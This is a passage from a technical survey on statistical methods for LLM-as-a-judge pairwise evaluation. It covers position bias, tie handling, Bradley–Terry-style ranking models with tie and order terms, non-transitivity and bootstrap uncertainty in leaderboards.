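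Forcing a winner raised the mean squared error of the predictions on RewardBench from 0.240 to 0.265, because a wrong winner is a bigger error than a wrong tie. Keeping the average as a fraction of a win gave lower errors, of 0.207 to 0.222. The evaluator must then treat the stable pairs in the same way, which pulls every win rate towards 50% and makes systems harder to tell apart.

Averaging the two orders helps little when the judge gives a high probability to its chosen passage both times. In Yu and colleagues' study, about 75% of the contradictory pairs had a probability above 0.95 for the chosen passage in both orders. If the judge gives A more than 0.95 in one order and less than 0.05 in the other, the average must lie between 0.475 and 0.525. Writing an explanation before the verdict makes this worse. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's verdict, on a scale from 0 to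 1, was 0.002 when it wrote an explanation first and 0.065 when it answered directly. GPT-4o was also slightly more accurate without the explanation, but Llama-3.1-8B was less accurate without it, so the evaluator should test the prompt on the judge being used.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *TrustJudge*, extend the averaging to prompts that offer a tie. Write $k = 1$ for a win by the first response, $-1$ for a win by the second and 0 for a tie, and let $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the judge's probabilities in the two orders. The rule computes

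$$m[k] = p_1[k] + p_2[-k]$$

and picks the outcome with the largest total. Suppose the judge gives A, tie and B probabilities of 0.50, 0.20 and 0.30 in one order, and 0.35, 0.15 and 0.50 in the other. The standard rule records a tie. The totals are 0.85, 0.35 and 0.80, so A wins narrowly. An evaluator who thinks that too narrow can set a tolerance and record a tie whenever the top two totals are within it.

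They wanted to remove contradictions between a judge's verdicts on several responses, most of which they traced to ambiguous ties. For example, a judge might tie A with B and B with C, but prefer A to C. They compared their rule with one that recorded a tie whenever the outcomes differed. Their rule reduced the share of five-response sets containing a contradiction from 15.2% to 4.4% with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, and from 24.3% to 6.0% with GPT-4o. It also raised agreement with the reference verdicts by 1.2 points for Llama and 2.8 for GPT-4o.

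Part of this improvement comes from having fewer ties, because the agreement measure counts a tie as wrong whenever the reference has a winner, and ties cause most of the contradictions. Fewer ties can't explain all of it, since picking winners at random would also remove ties but would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples.

Some of these patterns are also probably not errors. If a tie means "too close to tell", a judge can tie A with B and B with C but still prefer A to C, because two small differences can add up to a noticeable one. Brocai and Becker make this argument, and their data fit it. This pattern made up 4% to 29% of triples depending on the judge, while outright cycles made up 0.0% for every judge. Removing these patterns makes the results more consistent but not necessarily more accurate.

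*TrustJudge* also tests a tie-breaker that keeps the verdict from whichever ordering of the two responses is more predictable to the judge model. It removed almost as many contradictions with Llama-3.1-70B. However, there is no obvious reason why the more predictable ordering should produce the better verdict, so consistency alone is weak support for the tie-breaker.

### Taking a majority of balanced calls

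When the judge's probabilities are unavailable, an evaluator can estimate them by repeating the call equally often in each order, then take a majority vote. With two calls in each order, the votes split 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2. If the judge picks A with probability 0.95 in one order and 0.30 in the other, A wins the vote 47% of the time, B wins 5%, and 48% of votes are 2–2 ties. The four calls therefore settle about half of the 30 order-dependent pairs. If the judge always gives the same answer in a given order, as many do at temperature 0, all 30 pairs end in 2–2 ties and the extra calls add no information.

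Feng, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges*, show how much can depend on the rule for 2–2 votes. They collected votes from a Qwen judge on questions with known answers, in groups of four balanced across the orders. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 made repeated calls far more consistent but produced more 2–2 ties. Settling those ties with a fair coin instead of abstaining changed the estimated effect of temperature on accuracy by 9.84 percentage points. A fair coin settles half the ties correctly on average, so the share of ties must have risen by about 20 points.

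The choice can even reverse a comparison between judges. Suppose one judge picks the correct response 65% of the time in either order. A second judge also averages 65%, but does so by picking the correct response every time it comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second. With four balanced votes:

| Judge | Correct majority | 2–2 tie | Wrong majority | Accuracy if ties count as abstentions | Accuracy with a coin |
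|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No order effect | 56% | 31% | 13% | 56% | 72% |
| Strong order effect | 51% | 49% | 0% | 51% | 76% |

The judge with the order effect appears less accurate if the evaluator abstains on ties and more accurate if a coin flip breaks them. Reports of a voting scheme's accuracy should therefore give the shares of correct, tied and wrong votes separately.

### Whether a flip means the responses are equal

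The argument for recording a tie is that verdicts should flip when two responses are about equally good. Brocai and Becker found some support for this, since flips cluster among close pairs. But five of their six judges also flipped on 3% to 16% of the pairs in the quarter with the widest gaps, and Gemma-3-4B flipped on about half. Brocai and Becker interpret these flips as a sign that the judge and the human raters assess quality differently.

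In a harder test, Shaik, Villuri and Doboli (*Will the Judge Flip?*, 2026) gave 534 JudgeBench pairs to three small Qwen3 models and Llama-3.1-8B, with no tie option. Every pair has a correct answer, so an accurate judge would never call a tie. The judges flipped on 31.5% to 50.4% of pairs. Their first verdict was right on 60% to 69% of the pairs where they didn't flip, but on only 47% to 51% of the pairs where they did.

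The second range is mostly a result of arithmetic, so it isn't strong evidence that flipped verdicts are worthless. On a flipping pair, the two orders give opposite answers, so exactly one is right and accuracy averaged over both orders has to be 50%. Shaik and colleagues note that the comparison therefore doesn't show that swapping the responses lowers accuracy. It does show that neither order was much more trustworthy than the other, so without other information, half a point for each response is a fair score. Even when these judges gave the same verdict in both orders, they were wrong on 31% to 40% of pairs.

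Shaik and colleagues also ruled out chance as the cause of the changed verdicts. They repeated 100 pairs in the same order, always taking the judge's most likely next word, and no verdict changed. Swapping the order changed between 19 and 47 of the 100 verdicts, depending on the judge.

Yu and colleagues found contradictions that are even harder to describe as close calls. They paired passages with the top relevance grade for a query against irrelevant ones, and the models still contradicted themselves on nearly a third of these pairs. The researchers interpret a contradiction as the model treating the passages as equally relevant, but the high confidence in both orders suggests that position decided many of these verdicts. Averaging the two orders gives a half point either way. If position is the cause, however, an evaluator would be wrong to read the ties as evidence that two systems perform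 equally well.

It is therefore better to score a flip as half a point but store it under its own label, such as "order-dependent". That keeps the win rate unchanged and lets the evaluator find the pairs that may need a better judge or human review.

### Predicting a flip from one call

Judging every pair twice is wasteful if most verdicts are stable. Shaik and colleagues tried to predict from the first call alone which verdicts would flip. They recorded the model's activations just before it gave its verdict and trained a linear probe (a logistic regression) on them to estimate the probability of a flip. They used the second call only to label the training data.

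They measured the probes by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipping pair gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen stable one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.621 for Llama-3.1-8B to 0.850 for Qwen3-8B. This was 0.062 to 0.113 higher than the AUROC of a predictor that combined the judge's stated confidence, the verdict's raw scores, the lengths of the responses and the judge's choice. Without retraining, the same kind of probe had an AUROC of 0.685 to 0.853 on 1,802 MT-Bench comparisons.

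An evaluator could use such a probe to save calls by running the second order only for pairs with a high predicted risk, but Shaik and colleagues did not test this or measure any savings. Every flip the probe missed would count as a win for the response in the favoured position, so the evaluator would still need to randomise which response comes first. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial judges, and the four models tested are small. The result for Qwen3-8B is promising, but the probe is not yet a replacement for the second call.

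### Declared and assigned ties

A declared tie is the judge's verdict that two responses are equally good, whereas an assigned tie is one the evaluator records when the judge's verdict changes with the order of the responses. The number of declared ties can differ widely from the number of assigned ties, and neither is a reliable estimate of how often people would call a tie.

LLM judges declare few ties. Sharifymoghaddam, Upadhyay and colleagues (2025), in *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets*, had GPT-4.1 judge about 5,100 comparisons from Search Arena, where users compare answers from systems that search the web. Users called 20.5% of the comparisons ties and said both answers were bad in another 11.4%. GPT-4.1 declared a tie in only 4.25%, although its prompt called for one when two answers cited the same sources and gave nearly identical information. Because it declared so few ties, it also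 picked the opposite winner from users more often: in 1,102 comparisons, against 817 for a method that counted the relevant facts in each answer and called a tie when the counts were close.

Declaring few ties can be acceptable when the task requires a choice. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* studied one such task, picking the best of several responses to a prompt. GPT-5 judged 7,000 pairs in two ways, by scoring each response from 0 to 100 and by comparing the two directly. The separate scores were equal on 59.8% of pairs, largely because GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores. In direct comparison, it declared a tie on 3.9% of pairs.

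On 3,662 of the pairs with equal scores, the reference labels favoured one response. GPT-5's direct comparison named a winner on 97.9% of these and was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 50% for random choice. Its accuracy ranged from 66.3% where the gap was small to 94.1% where it was large. Direct comparison achieved 61.2% of the improvement that perfect selection would bring over random choice, and separate scoring achieved 21.1%. The sample included 500 deliberately easy pairs, which raised both figures, and the advantage was less dependable when GPT-5 had to choose among four responses. Even so, most of the equal scores reflected a coarse scale rather than equal quality.

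Assigned ties depend on the judge's position bias as well as on the responses. Yu and colleagues' models produced them on 24% to 45% of pairs, although no pair in the data was a tie. Assigned ties could fall on entirely different pairs from the ones human voters call ties, even if the rate is near 20% and might seem to match theirs. The evaluator can check this by comparing the ties with human labels pair by pair.

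### What forced choices cannot reveal

Some evaluators remove the tie option to get a clear decision. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove that this destroys information that no later analysis can recover. Suppose a rater would call a tie with probability $u$ and, when not calling a tie, would prefer A with probability $q$. Then

$$P(A) = (1-u)q, \qquad P(B) = (1-u)(1-q), \qquad P(\text{tie}) = u.$$

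If the prompt forbids ties and the rater falls back on the same preference, the rater picks A with probability $q$, whatever the value of $u$. Sixty choices of A out of 100 could come from a rater who never sees a tie and prefers A 60% of the time, or from one who sees ties in half the cases, prefers A in 30% and prefers B in 20%. More data would make the estimate of $q$ more precise but wouldn't help estimate $u$. If the rater settles ties at random, the data also can't separate real preferences from settled ties.

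Zhang and colleagues illustrated this with 1,000 simulated comparisons, a fifth of them true ties. When raters could declare ties, the model's estimate of the tie probability converged on the true value. When the model randomly relabelled each tie as a win for A or B, its estimate stayed about 0.1 too low.

Asking in both orders doesn't solve this problem, but it does solve another. In their model, $\theta$ is the judge's preference for A and $\beta$ its preference for the first position. The log-odds of choosing A over B are

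$$\ell_{AB} = 2\theta + 2\beta, \qquad \ell_{BA} = 2\theta - 2\beta,$$

with A first and B first respectively. Adding the two equations gives $\theta = (\ell_{AB} + \ell_{BA})/4$, and subtracting them gives $\beta = (\ell_{AB} - \ell_{BA})/4$. With only one order, the two quantities are inseparable. The tendency to call a tie cancels out of both equations. Under this model, the rate of contradictions in a forced choice therefore depends on preference and position bias, and not on how often the responses are equal.

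For probabilities of 0.95 and 0.30, the log-odds are 2.94 and −0.85, so $\theta$ is 0.52 and $\beta$ is 0.95. Without the position bias, the judge would pick A with probability 0.74, compared with 0.625 from simple averaging. With two possible outcomes, both methods always favour the same response, but they differ on how strongly.

Most judges return only a verdict, so *BayesJudge* has to estimate $\beta$ from many pairs. It makes the strong assumption that each judge has a single, constant position bias. A single $\beta$ would correct GPT-5.4-mini badly, for example, because the model favoured opposite positions in Brocai and Becker's two datasets. An evaluator who models the order effect should at least fit it separately for each task.

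The model also combines judges' verdicts with human labels, but correcting for position does not show whose preferences the judge resembles. Using summaries rated by three experts and five crowdworkers, Zhang and colleagues withheld a person's labels and tested how well the model could predict them. Adding GPT-4o-mini's verdicts in both orders raised accuracy for the experts from 43.7% to 65.3%, but lowered it for the crowdworkers from 68.9% to 42.3%.

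### Why two orders count as one observation

Judging 100 pairs in both orders produces 200 verdicts, but the two verdicts on each pair concern the same responses. They therefore tend to agree, and the second adds less information than a verdict on a new pair would.

Suppose a judge has no order effect and prefers A on 58 of 100 pairs and B on 42, each time in both orders. The second verdict on each pair adds no information, so there are only 100 independent observations. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.58 \times 0.42/100}$, or 4.9 points, and the 95% interval runs from 48.3% to 67.7%, which includes 50%. Treating all 200 verdicts as independent would reduce the standard error to 3.5 points and narrow the interval to between 51.2% and 64.8%, making A appear reliably better.

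More generally, if single verdicts have variance $\sigma^2$ and the two verdicts on a pair have correlation $\rho$, the variance of the win rate over $n$ pairs is

$$\frac{\sigma^2(1+\rho)}{2n}.$$

Counting every verdict separately assumes that $\rho$ is zero. The simplest remedy is to score each pair of verdicts as 1, 0.5 or 0 and calculate the standard error from those scores. In the earlier example, with 45 wins, 30 flips and 25 losses, the standard error is 4.1 points, compared with 3.5 if all 200 verdicts are counted separately. The 200 verdicts therefore give about the same precision as 145 independent ones.

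A judge can have a small standard error after folding and still be uninformative. A judge that always picks the first response gives every pair a score of 0.5, so the win rate is exactly 50% with a standard error of zero. The number of flips therefore has to appear next to the interval.

The same mistake can affect a ranking if an evaluator feeds both verdicts into a Bradley–Terry model as separate contests, which makes the confidence intervals for the strengths too narrow. Pairs can also depend on one another when they share a prompt. Wang, Yuan and colleagues had six pairs of proposals for each group of papers, and their confidence intervals became 11% to 27% wider when they resampled whole groups instead of single pairs.

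## Turning unstable verdicts and ties into a ranking

A win rate is enough to compare two systems. To rank many systems, especially when some pairs never met, evaluators usually fit the Bradley–Terry model. Writing $\pi_i$ for $e^{s_i}$, where $s_i$ is the strength of system $i$, shortens its formula to

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}.$$

The fitting software finds the strengths that make the recorded verdicts most probable. Adding the same number to every strength doesn't change the predictions, so by convention they usually sum to zero.

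This formula has no outcome for a tie and no term for the order of the responses, but LLM judges can declare ties and their verdicts can depend on that order. It also assumes that one number per system can account for its results against every opponent, which can be false for LLM verdicts.

### Three ways to include ties

The simplest way to handle ties is to count each one as half a win for each system and then fit the ordinary model, as Chatbot Arena did. Two older models instead give ties their own probability.

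The Rao–Kupper model, from 1967, assumes that a judge cannot separate two responses when the difference between them falls below a threshold. With a parameter $\nu \ge 1$, whose logarithm is the threshold,

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \nu\pi_j}.$$

The formula for $j$ is the same with the two systems exchanged, and the probability of a tie is whatever remains.

The Davidson model, from 1970, adds a tie term, $t = \nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}$, to the denominator instead:

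$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j + t}, \qquad P(\text{tie}) = \frac{t}{\pi_i + \pi_j + t}.$$

Take two systems of equal strength, so that $\pi_i = \pi_j = 1$. Rao–Kupper with $\nu = 2$ gives each system a win probability of 1/(1 + 2), which leaves one third for a tie. Davidson with $\nu = 1$ gives 1/(1 + 1 + 1), also one third. The models separate once the strengths differ. If $\pi_i$ is four times $\pi_j$, they predict:

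| Treatment | $i$ wins | Tie | $j$ wins | $i$'s win rate, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half a win each | not modelled | not modelled | not modelled | 80.0% |
| Rao–Kupper, $\nu = 2$ | 66.7% | 22.2% | 11.1% | 77.8% |
| Davidson, $\nu = 1$ | 57.1% | 28.6% | 14.3% | 71.4% |

The same strengths therefore mean different things under different models. Suppose A wins 45 comparisons against B, loses 25 and ties 30. The fitted gap in strength is 0.41 with half wins, 0.45 with Rao–Kupper and 0.59 with Davidson, although all three fits reproduce A's 60% win rate, counting each tie as half a win. Strengths from two leaderboards can be compared only if both leaderboards treat ties the same way.

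The order of the systems is much less sensitive to how ties are treated. In the Davidson model, the fitted strengths depend on the verdicts only through each system's points (one for a win, half for a tie) and the total number of ties. If every system has met every other equally often, the Davidson and half-win treatments both rank the systems by points, so their rankings can differ only when the schedule is uneven.

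### What human votes show about ties

The choice made little difference on Arena, even though its schedule is uneven. In *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) fitted 30 versions of the three models to 1.37 million human votes on 129 systems. Ties made up 20.4% of the votes. Kendall's tau between any two of the resulting rankings was at least 0.96. The top systems kept their places, and most of the changes were further down.

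Predicting ties was harder. A single $\nu$ for all systems fitted them badly, so Ameli and colleagues let it vary by pair, using a few extra parameters for each system. They tested the models on a held-out tenth of the votes. For Rao–Kupper, ten extra parameters per system cut the typical error in the number of ties per pair from 67 to 32. Twenty fitted the training votes better but overfitted, and the error on the held-out votes rose back to 66. An evaluator who wants only a ranking can therefore use half wins, but one who needs to predict how often two systems will tie should check any richer model on new data.

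One reason for the poor fit may be that both tie models make ties most likely between systems of similar strength. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Drawing Conclusions from Draws*, questioned that assumption with three sets of Arena votes, about 160,000 in total, of which 30% to 40% were ties. They used four rating systems that update after every vote: Elo, Glicko-2, TrueSkill and an online version of Bradley–Terry. Elo, for example, changes a system's rating by

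$$K(y - E),$$

where $E$ is the result the ratings predicted, $y$ is the actual result and $K$ sets the size of the step. A tie counts as $y = 0.5$. A system that the ratings expected to score 0.7 loses 0.2$K$ points for a tie, and its opponent gains them, so every tie pulls the two ratings together.

Tang and colleagues skipped these updates after ties but still tested the ratings' predictions on every vote, ties included. The average relative gain in accuracy was 3.0% for Elo, 1.1% for Bradley–Terry, 0.7% for Glicko-2 and 0.5% for TrueSkill. For Bradley–Terry on votes about search systems, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 47.3%. Skipping the same number of updates at random gave no improvement, so the gain did not come merely from making fewer updates.

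They also looked at when ties happen, using GPT-4.1 to rate 3,000 questions for difficulty and subjectivity from 0 to 5. Ties were 1.37 times as likely on questions with a difficulty of 0, and 1.35 times as likely on questions with a subjectivity of 0. The gap between the two systems' ratings hardly mattered. Only the tenth of votes with the widest gaps had fewer ties, and only by 4% to 11%. If a question is easy enough, a strong system and a weak one will both get it right.

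People declared all of these ties. The results imply that a declared tie may reflect the question more than the systems. The same could be true of ties declared by an LLM judge, but that needs a separate test. The results do not justify dropping assigned ties, which come from order flips. Order flips are most common on close pairs, so dropping assigned ties exaggerates leads.

Assigned ties don't belong in a Rao–Kupper or Davidson model either, at least when mixed with declared ties. The more a judge favours one position, the more assigned ties it produces and the larger the fitted $\nu$ becomes. An evaluator would then mistake position bias for an inability to tell similar responses apart. It is better to keep both original verdicts, record which response came first, and include that order in the model.

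### Adding a position term for each judge

Let $i$ be the system whose response comes first and $j$ the system whose response comes second. For judge $k$, the model becomes

$$\log\frac{P(i \text{ wins})}{P(j \text{ wins})} = s_i - s_j + b_k.$$

A positive $b_k$ means the judge favours the first position. With $b_k = 1$, it picks the first of two equally good responses 73% of the time. Statisticians have long used the same term to model home advantage in sport and the advantage of playing white in chess. Fathullah and Gales (2025), in *Generalised Probabilistic Modelling and Improved Uncertainty Estimation in Comparative LLM-as-a-judge*, offer the term as an alternative to calling the judge in both orders and averaging. Ordinary logistic regression software can fit it, with one row of data per call.

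The data must make it possible to separate the effect of position from the systems' strengths. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact condition for this when the comparisons link all the systems together. One pair shown in both orders is enough, and so is a loop of three systems with each pair shown in only one order. If A comes first against B, B first against C and C first against A, adding the three log-odds cancels the strengths and leaves only the position term, $3b_k$.

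A benchmark with a fixed baseline has no such loops. If the baseline always comes first, the data cannot distinguish a strong baseline from a judge that favours the first position. This position effect does not change the ranking of the other systems, because it shifts them all equally, but it makes their win rates against the baseline wrong. If the baseline comes first against some systems and second against others, and no pair is shown in both orders, the ranking itself is unreliable.

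Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, found uneven presentation orders in their MT-Bench data, where claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first, while llama-13b appeared mostly first. To correct for bias, they fitted a model with terms for position, length and the judge's preference for its own model family. Kendall's tau between the corrected and uncorrected rankings was 0.80, which means about one pair of systems in ten swapped order.

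That shows the terms matter, but it doesn't show that the corrected ranking is better, since Katoch and colleagues did not compare it with human votes. Their interval for the average position effect, −0.253 to 0.076, includes zero. They also estimated that GPT-4 favoured its own family. Removing that preference should lower those systems' strengths, but, puzzlingly, the systems affiliated with the judge's provider rose the most.

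Extra terms can also make the ranking less accurate when the judge has no bias to correct. In a simulation with an unbiased judge, *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (2026) found that a model with position and content-bias terms recovered 79% of the true top systems, compared with 86% for plain Bradley–Terry. An evaluator should therefore first measure the order effect on a sample of pairs, then check that the position term improves predictions on prompts not used to fit the model.

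If the judge can declare ties, the model needs both a position term and a tie term. Glickman (2025), in *Paired comparison models with strength-dependent ties and order effects*, describes a 1988 model that combines them. It multiplies the first system's $\pi$ by $e^{b/2}$ and the second's by $e^{-b/2}$ in the Davidson formula, but leaves the tie term $\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}$ unchanged. Ties are then most likely when the weaker response is in the favoured position and the position effect exactly offsets the difference in quality. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) proposes a model in which position affects which response wins but not whether there is a tie. However, the likelihood of this model may have several peaks, so the fitting software can settle on a poor solution.

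A constant tie or position term can also be too simple. In 19,453 tournament chess games between players of similar rating, Glickman found that draws were more common between stronger players, and found weaker evidence that stronger players gained more from playing white. An LLM judge's position preference can reverse between tasks, so each judge needs a separate position term for each task.

### Why averaging both orders shrinks the gaps

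Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove in *OSCAR* that a position term is still necessary when every pair is shown in both orders. Balanced orders remove the direction of the bias, but the averaged verdicts respond too weakly to differences in quality.

Their model gives each judge a sensitivity $\gamma$, which measures how strongly the judge's preference responds to a difference in quality $x$. Write $\sigma(z) = 1/(1 + e^{-z})$ and let $b$ be the position effect. The judge prefers a response with probability $\sigma(\gamma x + b)$ when it comes first and $\sigma(\gamma x - b)$ when it comes second. The average is

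$$m(x) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\sigma(\gamma x + b) + \sigma(\gamma x - b)\right].$$

For equally good responses, $x = 0$ and $m(0) = 1/2$, so neither response has an advantage. To find the apparent sensitivity, take the slope of the log-odds of $m$ at that point. It equals $m'(0)$ divided by $m(0)(1 - m(0))$, which is 1/4. Since the slope of $\sigma$ is $\sigma(1 - \sigma)$,

$$\text{apparent sensitivity} = 4\gamma\,\sigma(b)\,(1 - \sigma(b)).$$

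Now let $D$ be the judge's net preference for the first position when the responses are equally good, that is, the share of first choices minus the share of second choices. Then $\sigma(b) = (1 + D)/2$ and $1 - \sigma(b) = (1 - D)/2$, so the apparent sensitivity is

$$\gamma(1 - D^2).$$

A judge that picks the first of two equal responses 90% of the time has $D = 0.8$ and retains only 36% of its sensitivity. If an unbiased judge would prefer the better of two responses 62% of the time, a judge with this position bias would prefer it about 55% of the time, averaged over both orders.

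Wide gaps shrink proportionally less. A gap of 3 on the log-odds scale shrinks to 56% of its size instead of 36%. No single rescaling can undo this, so Cai and colleagues conclude that a Bradley–Terry model is generally wrong for order-averaged data.

With one judge and balanced orders, leaving out the position term mainly moves the fitted strengths closer together. This is more harmful with several judges, because some methods weight judges by their fitted sensitivity and will give a biased judge too little weight. Unbalanced orders can make the error larger. In one calculation by Liu and colleagues, the judge's true sensitivity is 1, its position effect is also 1, and the better response comes first in 40% of comparisons. Without a position term, the fitted sensitivity is 0.53, whereas with balanced orders it would be about 0.79.

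Adding a position term corrects the size of the gaps but doesn't recover the lost precision. For close responses, the information in one verdict is proportional to $p(1 - p)$, where $p$ is the probability that the judge picks the first response. This product is 0.09 when $p$ is 90% and 0.25 when $p$ is 50%, so the ratio is again 0.36, and the biased judge needs about 2.8 times as many calls for the same precision.

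Liu and colleagues tested the formula on verdicts from 18 judges comparing 45 systems. They estimated position effects and strengths on 594 questions, then fitted each judge's sensitivity on another 198, with and without the position effect. For 15 judges, the observed shrinkage closely matched $1 - D^2$, with a correlation of 0.99 between the logarithms of the two. Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity rose from 0.36 to 0.67 when the model included the position effect. Most judges lost much less sensitivity. The median judge kept 93% after averaging over both orders.

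The other three judges each had a sensitivity of zero in at least one of the fits, so the ratio was zero or undefined. One of them, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, picked the first response in over 99% of its verdicts on swapped pairs, and its sensitivity was zero even with the position term. The correction can recover a preference for quality that position bias hides, but it can't help when a judge's verdicts depend on position alone.

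Across four datasets, adding the position term reduced the error (log loss) in predicting the LLM judges' held-out verdicts by 14% to 23%. Liu and colleagues compared rankings from LLM verdicts with a human ranking based on 1,689 votes on six MT-Bench systems. Without a position term, the LLM verdicts put claude-v1 first and GPT-4 second. Adding the term moved GPT-4 to first and made the whole order match the human ranking.

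The reversal shows that position bias can change which system tops a leaderboard, but one swap between adjacent systems in a ranking of six is weak evidence that the method improves rankings in general. The method improved predictions of individual human votes only slightly, reducing log loss by 1.5%.

A judge's preference for its own model family is harder to separate from system strength than position bias is, because swapping the order of the responses does not reveal it. Liu and colleagues show that when all the systems and judges come from two families, two equal systems with unbiased judges can produce the same verdicts as two unequal systems when each judge's family effect cancels the difference. More data of the same kind will not show which is true, but adding a judge from a third family will.

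### Preferences that go in circles

Comparing each system with one fixed baseline is enough to rank them if the Bradley–Terry model holds. System $i$, with strength $s_i$, then beats baseline $c$ with probability $\sigma(s_i - s_c)$. This probability rises with $s_i$, so every baseline gives the same ranking. When preferences are circular (non-transitive), the ranking can depend on the baseline.

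Position bias alone can create such a cycle. A judge that always picks the first response will produce one if A comes first against B, B first against C and C first against A. A cycle can also arise from verdicts that are perfectly consistent on every prompt. Suppose the judge ranks three systems as follows, with each ranking applying to a third of the prompts:

- coding prompts: A, B, C
- writing prompts: B, C, A
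- mathematics prompts: C, A, B

Suppose A beats B on two thirds of prompts, B beats C on two thirds, and C beats A on two thirds. With C as the baseline, B (67% win rate) ranks above A (33%), although A beats B in direct comparison. With A as the baseline, C ranks above B, although B beats C.

In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) measured how often LLM judges' preferences were non-transitive, using 20 systems on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares each system with a fixed baseline. They ran each comparison in both orders, twice per order, and averaged the judge's probabilities. For sets of three systems, GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were non-transitive on 4.0% of prompts when the systems were far apart and 8.5% when all three were close. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were non-transitive on 21% to 23% of prompts, however far apart the systems were.

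Position bias caused some of the non-transitivity. Non-transitive results were more common on prompts where at least one of the three comparisons changed when the order of the answers was swapped. With GPT-4-Turbo, averaging both orders produced 17% to 44% fewer non-transitive results than choosing an order at random. But some occurred even on prompts where none of the comparisons changed. Letting the judge declare ties made both position bias and non-transitivity worse, but forcing it to choose a winner loses information.

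Over all prompts, Xu and colleagues found no cycles between systems, but the win rates were still inconsistent enough to change the rankings. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o each won half of their comparisons with each other, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus 68% of the time, but it won 72%. When the researchers used each of the 20 systems as the baseline in turn, only four systems kept the same rank throughout. Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that the choice of baseline had large effects with newer systems.

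### Round-robin comparison and cheaper schedules

In a round-robin, the evaluator compares every system with every other and fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the results, so the ranking doesn't depend on any single opponent. In the example with three kinds of prompts, all three systems get the same strength, which is a fair summary of a perfect cycle.

Xu and colleagues compared round-robin and baseline rankings with Chatbot Arena's human ranking, with and without a correction for response length. Among 20 systems there are 190 pairs, so Kendall's tau converts directly into the number of pairs in the wrong order:

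| Method | Kendall's tau | Pairs ordered differently from humans |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed baseline | 0.632 | 35 |
| Round-robin | 0.684 | 30 |
| Fixed baseline, length-corrected | 0.821 | 17 |
| Round-robin, length-corrected | 0.863 | 13 |

Round-robin comparison put four or five more pairs in the human order, whereas correcting for length did so for 17 or 18. An evaluator who has to choose would do better to correct for length bias first. A round-robin ranking still depends on which systems take part. Adding several near-copies of one system gives its strengths and weaknesses more weight in the other systems' results.

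The main drawback of a full round-robin is the number of matchups, since 20 systems need 190 instead of 19. For adding a system to an existing leaderboard, Xu and colleagues propose a schedule that resembles a binary search. After each matchup, the evaluator refits the model and picks a next opponent close to the new system's estimated strength. On a leaderboard of 20 systems, the newcomer then faces five opponents instead of 20. The resulting rankings agreed with human rankings almost as well as those from the full round-robin.

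Fathullah and Gales choose each comparison by the probability that it will correct the ranking. If the current estimates put $i$ above $j$ by $\mu_i - \mu_j$, and the variance of that difference is $v_{ij}$, the probability that the true order is the reverse is

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\mu_i - \mu_j}{\sqrt{v_{ij}}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The evaluator next compares the pair with the highest value. To rank 16 summaries of one article, a small judge averaged over both orders needed 14 to 20 comparisons to reach 90% of the performance it had with all 240. An earlier rule, which minimised overall uncertainty, needed 24 to 60. These rankings were of single responses, so the savings may differ for whole systems, where each matchup covers many prompts.

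### Uncertainty in the ranks

A list of ranks looks equally definite whether the systems are far apart or nearly level. To show the difference, the evaluator can resample the prompts, a method called the bootstrap:

1. From the $n$ prompts in the test set, draw $n$ at random with replacement, so that some appear several times and others not at all.
2. For each drawn prompt, take all of its verdicts together: every pair of systems, both orders, every repeat and every judge.
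3. Refit the whole model, including the position and tie terms, and record each system's rank and strength.
4. Repeat this 1,000 times or more.
5. For each system, report the range that contains the middle 95% of its ranks. For each pair of neighbours, report how often one finished above the other.

Suppose A finishes above B in 870 of 1,000 resamples, and both always finish above the rest. Each then has a rank interval of 1 to 2, so the evaluator should not present A as the clear winner.

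Keeping a prompt's verdicts together matters because they are not independent. Liu and colleagues showed the effect in simulations with eight systems, five judges and correlated verdicts within each prompt. They calculated 95% intervals for the win probabilities with a formula instead of the bootstrap, but also treated the prompt as the unit. These intervals contained the true value 94.4% to 95.2% of the time, compared with only 83% to 84% for intervals that treated every verdict as independent.

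In some resamples, a system may win or lose every comparison, which makes its fitted strength infinite. A small penalty on large strengths prevents this. Rank intervals are least reliable when systems are almost equal in strength, so the evaluator should also publish an interval for the difference in strength between each pair of systems. With 20 systems there are 190 pairs, and about nine or ten of the 95% intervals will miss the true value by chance.

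Resampling prompts measures only the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, so it cannot detect a bias that the model leaves out. When Liu and colleagues omitted the position, length and family terms from the same simulations, the share of intervals containing the true value fell from 55% with 1,000 verdicts to 36% with 10,000, because the extra data narrowed the intervals around the wrong values.

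## Panels of judges from different model families

Repeating calls, swapping the order of the responses and fitting a position term cannot correct a judge that prefers the wrong things in a response. To offset such preferences, an evaluator can combine the verdicts of a panel of LLM judges on the same pair. The judges come from different model families (usually different companies) in the hope that they have different weaknesses, so that most of the panel will be right when one member is wrong. A panel helps less when its members often make the same mistakes.

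### How to run a panel

1. Choose judges from different model families, and check on a sample that each one returns usable verdicts.
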